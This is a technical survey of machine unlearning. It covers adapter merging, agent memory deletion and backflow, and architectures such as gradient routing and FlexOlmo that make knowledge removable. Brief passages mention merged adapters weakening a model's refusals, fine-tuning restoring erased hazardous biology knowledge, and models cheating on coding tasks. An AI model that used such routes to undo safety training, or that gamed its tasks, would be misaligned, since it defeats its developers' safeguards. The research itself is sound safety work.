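Repeated edits to one set of weights can damage a network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, instead train a separate adapter for each unlearning request, starting from the same original network, and then merge all the adapters into one. Their method, Merging for Continual Unlearning (MCU), is different from minor component unlearning, which has the same abbreviation.

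They tested MCU on language models that also accept pictures, after training the models on invented medical reports and labour contracts. The benchmark has 100 requests, each to forget seven people. For each set of adapters, MCU works as follows:

1. Express the adapters' weight changes in a shared set of coordinates, and keep the six strongest directions of each change.
2. Shrink the few coordinates that are much larger than the rest.
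3. Adjust the directions from different requests so that they no longer work against each other.
4. Add the results, multiply the sum by a fixed coefficient and add it to the original weights.

The third step deals with cancellation between adapters. In the logit example, if one adapter lowers the true answer's logit by 6 and an adapter for another request happens to raise it by 2, adding both lowers it by only 4.

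The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about pictures of the documents after 50 requests. The forgotten people are those in the latest requests. The last two methods update the same network at every request. MMUnlearner was designed for models that handle both pictures and text.

| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Adapters simply added | 47.9% | 80.7% |
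| MCU without step 3 | 36.0% | 84.2% |
| MCU | 31.4% | 85.4% |
| Gradient difference, in sequence | 15.2% | 47.8% |
| MMUnlearner, in sequence | 39.0% | 46.6% |

MCU achieves a much better balance than the sequential methods. Most of its advantage over simple addition comes from its first two steps, which lower accuracy on the forgotten people by about 12 percentage points. The third step lowers it by another 5.

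Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured rebound, a renewed rise in accuracy on earlier targets as later requests arrive. They tested the network after every ten requests and averaged the changes in accuracy between tests, counting any fall as zero. Over all 100 requests, the average rise was 1.12 points for MCU and 5.45 for MMUnlearner. Across the nine intervals between tests, the rises add up to about 10 and 49 points, though falls may have offset some of them.

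Gradient difference had even less rebound, at 0.28 points, but its accuracy on retained people was only 45.5%, compared with 75.6% for MCU. A badly damaged network can have little rebound simply because it answers most questions poorly. After 50 requests, MCU and MMUnlearner had almost the same rebound, at 1.86 and 1.95 points, so MCU's advantage appeared only in the longer sequence.

### Adapters share effects

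Leaving one request's adapter out of a merge can restore little of the knowledge it was meant to remove, because the other adapters can suppress knowledge about people they were never trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 adapters, leaving out each in turn and merging the other 19. Without the third step, accuracy on the people from the omitted request was on average only 5.64 points higher than with that request's adapter alone, and for one request it was lower.

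They call this unlearning transfer and treat it as partly useful. But it also looks like collateral damage, because the other 19 adapters were not trained to forget the people in the omitted request. The scores for retained people may not reveal this damage, because each adapter's training included examples of people to retain.

The third step made the effects easier to separate. The average recovery rose to 12.57 points, and leaving out an adapter had less effect on the other requests (1.73 points on average, down from 2.58). The adapters still shared some effects, so a developer who withdraws one request cannot assume the network will return to how it would have been without that request.

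Sharing may also help to explain why MCU works. On Qwen2-VL-7B, MCU multiplies the sum of the adapters by 0.4. In the logit example, this reduces a shift of $-6$ to $-2.4$, which leaves the true answer with a logit of 3.6 and a probability of 0.97. For the merged network to forget, either the individual adapters must overshoot or adapters for other requests must add to the shift.

Merging gives the same result whatever the order of the removal requests. Merging 100 finished adapters took about four minutes without a graphics processor. But each new merge starts from the original weights, so the developer has to keep a complete copy of the original network, which still contains the removed knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stored adapters could help with audits and with reversing removals. They did not test whether further training brings the knowledge back.

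Erasing many related concepts has been harder in image generators. *DyME* (2025) warns that simply combining LoRA adapters can cause conflicts between concepts. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) found that several existing methods left the generator unable to produce coherent pictures when erasing 30 kinds of bird or 30 people. Its own method groups related concepts, which reduced the size of the added modules from 28.5 to 7.11 megabytes.

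### Networks that grow

Some networks gain a new module for every task. In a progressive network, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), each module is a complete network called a column. When a new task arrives, the developer freezes the existing columns and trains a new one. Each layer of the new column reads the layer below it and also the corresponding layer in the older columns. With two columns, layer $i$ of the new one computes

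$$h_i^{(2)} = f\!\left(W_i\, h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i\, h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right)$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the activations of the old and new columns, $W_i$ and $U_i$ are the new weights, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. Training never changes the first column, so learning the second task cannot damage the first.

This makes it hard to remove the first task. Suppose the first column learned to detect wheels, and the second recognises a truck when

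$$3 \times \text{wheels} + 1 \times \text{cargo bed} > 2$$

For a picture with both features at 1, the sum is 4. Removing the first column lowers the sum to 1, and the network no longer recognises the truck. Keeping the first column and deleting only its output layer avoids this problem, but the column still has everything it learned, so someone could train a new output layer to read it.

The second column may also have copied some of the knowledge. It can learn to detect wheels with its own weights while the first column's activations guide its training. Even if it copied nothing recognisable, its weights would probably have been different without the first column. Exact unlearning therefore means deleting the old column and retraining every later one. In a network with ten columns, deleting the first means retraining the other nine, while deleting the last requires no retraining.

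Rusu and colleagues trained progressive networks on Atari games and measured how sensitive each new column was to the features it received from older ones. As the number of columns grew, new columns relied on a smaller proportion of those features. Deleting an old column might therefore damage later ones less, but the measurements don't show how much of the old column's knowledge was copied into them.

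### Ten adapters, 1,024 networks

A test of an unlearned network applies only to the combination of modules running at the time. If users can switch 10 adapters on or off independently, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible networks. With 20 adapters there are more than a million, and if users can also set each adapter's strength, the number is unlimited.

Testing the adapters one at a time is not enough, because their effects can add up. Suppose that after unlearning, the true answer has a logit of $-4$, and each of three adapters raises it by 2. With any one of them attached, the answer has a probability of 0.12, which might pass a test. If their effects add, attaching all three raises the probability to 0.88. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports a similar problem with safety training, where adapters that seem harmless separately can weaken a model's refusals when merged.

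If the effects of the adapters added up, as they do in this example, eleven tests (one without adapters and one for each adapter) would be enough to predict all 1,024 results. Real networks are nonlinear, so the predictions could be wrong. Testing all 45 pairs would reveal some of the interactions but could still miss those that appear only when three or more adapters are combined.

A developer could also test combinations at random. As with random test questions, even if 300 in a row passed, about 1% of all combinations could still fail, or about ten of the 1,024. This may be good enough unless someone is searching for a combination that fails.

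The developer cannot test an unlearned model with adapters that do not exist yet. Users of image generators commonly train small adapters to add a person or style. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) describes adapters that restored celebrities to a generator after unlearning had supposedly removed them. For a model with public weights, the developer can at best say which adapters and combinations it has tested.

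### Models that already exist

Unlearning in one network does not change copies that other people have already made. Suppose a hospital downloaded a model with weights $W_0$ and fine-tuned it to get $W_0 + \Delta_{ft}$. If the original developer later applies an unlearning update $\Delta_u$ and publishes $W_0 + \Delta_u$, the hospital's model stays the same unless someone changes it too.

McKinney and colleagues tested whether the same update works on a fine-tuned model. They computed the update once for a language model with about 7 billion weights, and added it to fine-tuned versions:

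$$W_0 + \Delta_{ft} + \Delta_u$$

K-FADE searches for the weight change that most lowers the probability of the forget texts for a given change in the outputs on retained text. On the original model, it reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. Adding the same update to fine-tuned versions of the model also lowered their accuracy, even when the fine-tuning had included some of the hazardous texts. K-FADE's update transferred better than those of the two other methods in the comparison, one of which was RMU.

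McKinney and colleagues suggest that a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could add the update again after each round of training. It would have to do so every time, because no method they tested survived fine-tuning. After only 200 training steps, nearly all the accuracy on the biology questions had returned. For image generators, *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) includes a study of moving erasing adapters between models without further training.

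An adapter trained on the original network can also be attached to the unlearned one. No published experiment appears to test this directly, but the resulting weights are $W_0 + \Delta_u + BA$, the same sum as before with $BA$ in place of $\Delta_{ft}$. The results of McKinney and colleagues therefore suggest that part of the removal would survive, at least with K-FADE. The result might differ, however, because their fine-tuning could change all the weights, while a LoRA adapter can only make a low-rank change.

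A direct test would need adapters trained on the original network for different purposes, some close to the removed subject and some unrelated. The experimenter would attach each adapter to the original network, the unlearned network and, where possible, a reference network retrained without the subject. Comparing the three would show whether the adapter brings back removed knowledge or supplies it itself. The comparison would also show whether the adapter still does its job on the unlearned network, since its users have a reason to keep the original network if it doesn't.

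## If the system also keeps a memory, is changing the weights enough?

Changing the weights is not enough if the system can still read the removed fact from a file. Many language models now run inside agents, which combine a model with a memory it can read and write, and with tools such as web search. When a message $x_t$ arrives, the agent searches its memory $M_t$ for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input. The model may call a tool, whose result also joins the input, and then writes an answer $a_t$. Finally, the agent saves something about the exchange. If $r$ is the search, $w$ is the saving step and we leave out the tools, then

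$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\, r(M_t, x_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = w(M_t, x_t, a_t)$$

The agent's answer depends on both its weights $\theta$ and its memory $M_t$. Unlearning changes only the weights, and deleting a record changes only the memory. The agent may then save its answer in memory.

### What deleting a record leaves behind

Deleting a record removes all of that record, but agents also store things they made from it, such as summaries, user profiles and embeddings (lists of numbers that let a search find text with a similar meaning). Xu and colleagues add that a saved snapshot of the system can restore a deleted record.

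*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a private code, let it build a summary, deleted the original record and then asked for the code. The agent, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the right code for 68% of 200 invented users, and for 64% of another 200 whose details followed different patterns. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it. When the experimenters also removed the summary and rebuilt it from the remaining records, the agent no longer gave the right code for any user.

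The summary in this test joined the records word for word, so it was bound to contain the code. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used summaries that kept only key facts about the user, which dropped most of the codes. With Gemma 3 12B, an attacker recovered 21% of the codes whether or not the experimenters had deleted the original record. Rewriting the summary, deleting it or blacking out the code in it each reduced recovery to zero. The deletion test covered only 50 conversations, so it could have missed rare leaks.

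A model can also rebuild a deleted code from parts left in memory. In another test, Saleh and colleagues stored each code's three parts in separate records and told the model how to combine them. Three models rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes, although no complete code remained in memory. When the requested answer format differed from the one the scoring program expected, the program counted no leaks from two of the models, even though about three quarters of their replies contained the code.

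These deletions worked because the experimenters knew which summaries came from which records. Ordinary records can also reveal a secret without having come from the message that stated it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with scattered evidence for each. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. If $D$ is the set of messages that state the secret and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every minimal combination of other messages that implies it, a deletion $X$ succeeds only when

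$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \;\text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

Suppose any two of three messages are enough to work out the secret. If the developer deletes only one, the other two are still enough to work it out, so they must delete two.

Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them. Models given all the surviving evidence still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model from 20 search results, left 39% to 76% recoverable, although deleting five well-chosen messages would always have been enough. The extra deletions fell short mainly because the search often failed to find the evidence. The agents' own searches also missed much of the surviving evidence when someone asked about the secret, which made the agents look safer than they were.

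The record may still have been deleted successfully. The evidence was designed to reveal the secret on its own, so an agent that had never received the original message could have worked it out too, just as a retrained model could still infer the woman's health. A user who wants nobody to find out the secret needs more than one message deleted.

Conversation memory inside the model raises a different problem, because the numbers a model stores for each piece of text it reads also depend on the text before it. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the numbers for one exchange, but that exchange had already influenced the numbers stored after it. For some records, an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange.

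Deleting a fact from the store can be enough if the model was designed to keep its facts outside its weights. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested such a model with 12,228 deletions from its database. The model produced the deleted answer from its weights alone in only 0.11% of cases, and the remaining leaks came through retrieval. We can't expect the same result from ordinary language models, because they store many facts in their weights.

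### How a deleted fact comes back

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "backflow" for the return of deleted information from memory to model or from model to memory. Suppose a hospital's agent has the record "Anna Lind takes lithium" in its memory, and its model was also trained on that record.

First, suppose the hospital unlearns the record in the weights but leaves a ward summary that mentions Lind's lithium. A doctor asks whether Lind can take ibuprofen. The agent retrieves the summary and adds it to the model's input, and the model outputs a warning that ibuprofen can raise her lithium level. The weights may no longer hold anything about Lind, but the answer still reveals that she takes lithium.

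Now suppose the hospital cleans the memory completely but leaves the weights alone. The doctor asks the same question, and the model gives the same warning from what it learned in training. The agent saves the exchange, which puts the fact back in memory as a new entry with no link to the deleted record. Even if the hospital removes the fact from the weights the next day, the agent can still retrieve this entry.

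A filter on new memory entries can help. Saleh and colleagues tested one that blocks an entry if it exactly matches the deleted text. It stopped the agent from writing the code back, but had no effect on copies already in memory. It would also miss a reworded entry such as "Lind is on a mood stabiliser".

Writing a recovered code back to memory made Qwen more likely to repeat it in a later session. Among the first group of users whose codes it had recovered, Qwen repeated all 76 codes when it could save them and 64 when it could not. Two other models showed no consistent effect. The codes in these tests came from leftover memory, so the tests do not measure how often a model writes a fact from its weights into a clean memory.

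### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues proposed Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) in February 2026 to clean the memory and the weights together. It keeps a dependency graph, in which each memory entry is a node and a link runs from each entry to anything made from it. When someone asks for a deletion, SBU works as follows:

1. Add the record's identifier to a blocklist, so that searches skip it immediately.
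2. Follow the links to everything derived from the record. Mark the agent's own reflections as outdated, lower a counter on each item that other records also support, and delete items whose counter reaches zero.
3. Delete the record and its embedding.
4. Train the weights to forget.

The hospital's system would delete a summary made only from Lind's record and keep a general entry about lithium that two other patients' records also support. A ward summary that covers Lind and two other patients is harder to handle. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about this case, since their formula deletes everything derived from the record but their description keeps shared items. An unchanged summary could still name Lind's medication, so it is safer to rebuild it from the other patients' records, as Saleh and colleagues did.

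For the weights, SBU uses a second network with random weights $\theta_0$, which has learned nothing. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big] + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0})\big]$$

The first term preserves correct answers on retained questions. The second makes the model's predictions on forget questions resemble those of the random network, which spreads its probability over many tokens. $T$ is a temperature that flattens both distributions before the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting.

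Wang and colleagues clean the memory first because the agent could otherwise retrieve Lind's medication during this training, putting it in the input while the model is supposed to be unlearning it. But if doctors keep using the agent between the two steps, it still has the old weights and can write the fact back to memory. The hospital would need to stop the agent from saving anything until the training finishes, or search the memory again afterwards.

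The main test used a medical language model with 8 billion weights, a memory of 2,000 entries and questions from medical licensing exams. The goal was to forget 100 of the questions. The last column shows the membership-inference score, where 0.5 is ideal.

| | Forget questions correct | Unseen test questions correct | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
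| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both (SBU) | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing the weights accounted for most of the fall in accuracy. Cleaning the memory as well lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, or about one question, but had a clearer effect on membership inference. In a separate interaction test, searches for the material always succeeded before deletion and never afterwards.

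The 73% is hard to interpret because it depends on the aim of the unlearning. Before unlearning, the agent did about as well on the unseen test questions as on the forget questions, so a model that had never trained on the forget questions would probably get around 90% of them right. SBU went too far if the aim was to match that model, but not far enough if the aim was to remove the medical knowledge itself, since most of it is still there.

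Exam questions are also a poor substitute for patient records, because many sources teach the same medical facts, while only a few documents may mention Lind's lithium. These scores don't measure backflow directly either. A direct test would be to clean the memory, let the agent work through many new sessions, and then search its new entries for the deleted facts.

### AUBench and the problem of tools

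Tools give an agent another way to find a removed fact. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (October 2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues introduced the Agent Unlearning Benchmark (AUBench) to test three channels: weights, memory and tools. They turned TOFU's 200 invented authors into profiles and used them to build a memory and 800 local web pages that the agent could search. They then used gradient difference (GD), its KL variant and NPO to make two models forget ten of the authors.

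The table shows how closely the wording of the answers matched the correct answers, from 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for the forgotten authors and the second is for the others.

| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
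| KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

The clearest example is KL on Qwen3-8B. Of the three methods, it scored lowest on the forgotten authors when the model was tested alone, but highest when the agent had memory and search. A developer who chose a method by testing only the model would have picked the method that leaked most in the full agent.

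Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore access to forgotten facts, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Memory raised the average score by about 22 points for the retained authors but by only 4 for the forgotten ones. The two increases should have been closer if the memory had held equally useful records of both groups. Lin and colleagues also describe the memory inconsistently. In the main text, they say they built it from the same data as the 200 profiles, but in a figure caption they say it contains no record of the forgotten authors.

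One example does suggest that memory restored a fact. After NPO, Qwen left out the jobs of the author Raven Marais's parents, but with memory it correctly mentioned that one parent was a zoologist. However, the weights might still have held this fact, and the memory might only have prompted the model to recall it.

We can learn even less about forgetting from the search results, because search lowered the scores for retained authors too. If an agent can't use search to answer questions about retained authors, its results can't show whether search would restore knowledge of the forgotten ones. With search but no memory, Qwen left between 24% and 58% of questions unanswered. Llama rarely left an answer blank, but its answers were worse. In the Marais example, Qwen with search described the childhood of a different author.

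Even with a working search tool, high scores would not show what the weights hold. If a web page gives the title of Marais's first book, any competent model can repeat it, including one that never trained on the author. Whether repeating it counts as a failure depends on the request. If the agent must not reveal the fact at all, the developer has to remove the page or block access to it. The developer could also train the model never to search for Marais, but the model would then have to recognise the name, as the Spiderman filter had to recognise Spiderman.

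Comparing the unlearned agent with a retrained reference that has the same memory and tools would separate these cases. Suppose both agents answer 90% of questions when the page is available, but without it the unlearned agent answers 30% and the reference 10%. The 20-point difference would suggest that some knowledge remains in the weights. The experimenter could also give both agents an incomplete clue, such as the book's year and genre, to see whether it helps the unlearned agent more. That would test whether memory reactivates knowledge that the weights still hold.

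AUBench's design includes such a reference, but the results tables omit it. Lin and colleagues also did not run the original models with memory or search, or test a method that cleans the memory. Their results therefore can't show how much changing the weights helped the full agent, or whether SBU would have done better.

### When memories become training data

A developer may also use an agent's saved conversations to train the next model. Suppose the hospital copies its agent's memory into a training queue on Monday and deletes Lind's record on Tuesday. If nobody removes the copy from the queue, Friday's training puts information about her medication into the weights, even if they had never held it before. Xu and colleagues include training queues among the places data must be deleted from.

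The hospital can easily remove the record from the queue before Friday, but after that it has to unlearn the record from the weights, with all the difficulties described earlier. Summaries make this harder, because one record may have become several training examples with different wording, and deleting the original text would not remove them.

The hospital could limit the damage by labelling every training example with the records it came from, and by training only an adapter on those examples. To delete Lind's record, the hospital would train a new adapter without the examples that came from that record. As with the SISA adapters, this would not remove anything the frozen model had learned. The method also requires complete labels. Labels are most likely to be wrong for conversations in which an earlier model repeated her medication from its own weights, because nothing links those conversations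 to her record.

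## Can a network be built so that a part can be taken out later?

A developer who knows before training what people may want removed can train the model to store that knowledge in weights that are easy to delete. This avoids the hardest part of ordinary unlearning, separating concepts that already share weights. SISA uses separate networks. Newer designs share most of the network and reserve a small part for a subject, a data owner or a single example.

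### Sending a subject's updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called gradient routing, in a paper of the same name. It uses a mask to decide which weights each training example may change. In the simplest form, weight $i$ has a mask $m_i(x)$ of 0 or 1 for example $x$, and the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

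To make a subject removable, the developer adds spare neurons to some layers and trains the network so that text about the subject mainly updates those neurons, although the whole network still helps to produce the output. The developer deletes the spare neurons at the end, then trains the network a little further on other text to repair the damage from the deletion.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When they had labelled all of these stories, filtering them out before training was the removal method most resistant to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also worsened performance on the other stories, increasingly so as more stories were routed.

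Routing can deal with stories nobody has labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. A network with two weights shows how it could work. Suppose the network outputs $a+b$, the correct output for the subject is 1, and both weights start at 0. The developer will later delete $a$ and keep $b$. Labelled examples change only $a$, and unlabelled ones change both. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2$, so each example moves the weights it can change by an amount proportional to the remaining error, $1-a-b$.

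If half the examples are labelled and the order is random, $a$ changes about twice as much as $b$. Training ends near $a=\tfrac23$ and $b=\tfrac13$, so deleting $a$ leaves an output of about $\tfrac13$. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half, the other half would have trained $b$ to 1. Routing works even better if the labelled examples come first, because $a$ then reaches 1 and no error remains to change $b$.

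This depends on unlabelled examples passing through the removable part. In DEMix, an older design, they pass only through the part the developer keeps, which therefore has to learn the subject itself. In the same test, DEMix failed whenever any labels were missing.

Absorption can also extend to related words. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

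Their largest test was less convincing. They routed 20 words, including "virus", "DNA" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so it initially did more damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. After brief training on ordinary text and then on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on the web pages. Some targeted removal survived, but a loss 0.18 higher means the model gives the correct next token only about 17% less probability on average.

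### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The original masks block gradients at the outputs of neurons, which disturbs the training of earlier layers and still lets the forget texts change some of the weights that should be protected. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) computes the gradients for these texts normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It also switches off the removable weights for some text known to be unrelated to the subject, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

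They measured how much knowledge leaks into the protected weights by training small models on stories in English and Spanish and then removing Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, all the unlabelled text counts as leaked by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging. But even the largest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English.

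A harder test tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from an automatic classifier. SGTM set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss, so 100% means no change.

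| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The loss of general knowledge looks like 5%, but the filtered models were trained on other articles with the compute that filtering saved, so SGTM did about 14% worse than the weak filter. It also lost much more of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the weak filter did, while removing only slightly more biology.

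SGTM's removal was about as durable as filtering when the models were trained further on a mixture of biology and other articles. The SGTM model needed 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's loss on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. SGTM's lead over the weak filter disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that had equally good general knowledge.

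Before deletion, the SGTM model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. A developer who wanted to give trusted biologists the complete model would therefore have little biology knowledge to offer them. Looser masks raised the figure to 70%, but it was then still 12% after deletion.

### A module for each subject

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a successor for this use, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. Text about virology runs through the shared network and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). These shared updates help the model learn the subject, but leave some of that knowledge in the shared weights.

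A GRAM model with 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It came close to the results of training five differently filtered models, using a fifth of the compute. Each module can be kept or removed, which gives 16 possible combinations. When only half the training data had labels, removing the relevant modules lowered performance on those subjects to that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering lowered it only to that of a model 85% of the way through.

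A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were available. It trains the shared network on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a LoRA adapter on each sensitive subject. Much of GRAM's benefit may therefore come from keeping labelled data away from the shared weights, which doesn't require routing. GRAM did better when labels were missing or when several modules were in use at once.

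Roland and colleagues found similar patterns in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though they trained each of the two largest sizes only once. Their relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 92 million that SGTM withstood. They expect more training to bring back some knowledge even in filtered models.

The approach may also work for behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed examples of cheating on coding tasks into removable adapters on frozen models with up to 32 billion weights.

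### Experts that their owners can withdraw

*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), divides a mixture-of-experts model by data owner. A publisher, for example, can contribute an expert trained on its news archive without handing over the archive, and withdraw the expert later.

Each owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights. The owner copies the model's feed-forward layers to make a new expert, puts the copy beside the original in a two-expert model, and trains only the copy and its row of router weights, keeping the public expert and the attention layers frozen. Each new expert therefore learns to work with the same public expert, and so indirectly with the other new experts. In a version with four experts, leaving out this step lowered the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8.

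An ordinary router learns by comparing all the experts on everyone's data, which is impossible here. Instead, each owner uses an existing program to turn sample documents into vectors, then averages the vectors to get the starting value of its expert's router row. Training the two-expert model then adjusts that row. To combine the experts, the developer stacks the rows into one matrix.

Each private expert's row was trained against only the public expert's row, so its scores may be too high when the private experts are combined. A negative bias on the private experts corrects for this. Suppose a token scores 1.8 for news, 1.2 for code and 1.0 for the public expert, and the layer uses the two experts with the highest scores. Without a bias, it would use news and code. With a bias of $-0.5$ on both private experts, the scores become 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so it uses news and public. If the publisher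 withdraws, the developer deletes the news expert and its row, and the layer uses public and code without any retraining.

Shi and colleagues built a model with 37 billion weights from the public expert and seven others. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. A large drop in news writing was unlikely, though, since the full model scored 80.7 and the public model alone scored 76.0. Removing the mathematics expert would probably lower performance in mathematics far more, because the corresponding scores were 48.5 and 8.2.

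Keeping the data separate can lower performance even if nobody withdraws their data. A four-expert version averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 with twice as much compute and 46.3 with equal compute.

FlexOlmo gives the strongest guarantee of these designs, because no other weights train on the owner's data. But the guarantee is weaker if the developer tunes the router after the merge, an optional step that improves it using public documents similar to each owner's private ones. A classifier trained on the private data picks these documents, so the tuned router depends slightly on that data, and deleting the owner's expert does not undo this. Skipping the tuning lowered the eight-expert model's average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss for removing an owner's data more completely.

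Withdrawing a part does not remove it from copies already made, and those copies can leak some of its training data. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract the mathematics data, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of the sampled documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them. They recommend differentially private training for owners with sensitive data.

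### Deleting an example's key

MUNKEY, the method Laguna and colleagues propose for image classifiers, stores a memory entry for every training image. Each entry has a key, which a frozen encoder computes from the image, and a token, a vector the classifier learns during training. The classifier takes both the image and the token as input. A new image has no token of its own, so the program finds the stored keys most similar to the new image's key, runs the classifier once with each of their tokens, and averages the results. To forget a training image, the developer deletes its key and token.

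The classifier could memorise images in its weights without using the tokens, or use only the tokens and not the pictures. To prevent both, training hides either the token or the picture at random. Sometimes it also replaces an image's token with an average of its neighbours' tokens, which is the input the classifier will get after a deletion.

The main measure compared each method with a retrained network, averaging the differences in accuracy on test, retained and forgotten images and in a membership-inference score. When a random 10% of CIFAR-10's photographs were deleted, MUNKEY differed by 0.56 points and the best of the other approximate methods by 2.71. On pictures of skin diseases the differences were 1.27 and 2.93, but when only 2% of those pictures were deleted, they were almost the same (1.57 and 1.61). MUNKEY took almost no time to delete images, while the other methods took between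 23 seconds and half an hour.

MUNKEY was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a standard network of the same size (92.6% compared with 78.1%). Copying the labels of the nearest stored pictures gave 91.1%, so most of the improvement came from the encoder, which had been trained on other photographs.

Deleting an entry does not undo the changes that its image made to the shared classifier. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages separation but does not formally guarantee it. When they ran the classifier without any tokens, membership inference did little better than chance, which suggests that few traces remained. A relearning test would be a useful further check. The encoder could also leak information about an image it was trained on, so they tried one trained on separate pictures and report that the method still worked.

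### What has to be known beforehand

The designs differ most in what they can remove and in what they leave behind.

| Design | What the developer can remove | What the shared weights may still hold | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | A subject chosen before training | Part of what unlabelled text taught | 0.7 billion weights |
| SGTM | A subject chosen before training | The same, but less | 254 million |
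| GRAM | Any of several chosen subjects | The same, plus the updates let through | 5 billion |
| FlexOlmo | Everything from one owner | Nothing from that owner, unless the router was tuned | 37 billion |
| MUNKEY | Any training image | General patterns learned from the image | ViT-Base, about 86 million |

None of them would help much with an unforeseen request to forget Spiderman. Removing a virology module would not remove him, and removing one owner's data may not be enough, because pictures of him may be spread across every owner's data. FlexOlmo can remove a single record only by retraining the record owner's expert, which took 50 billion tokens to train. MUNKEY can delete any picture of him, but the classifier may still recognise him, just as it still classified most of the deleted photographs correctly.

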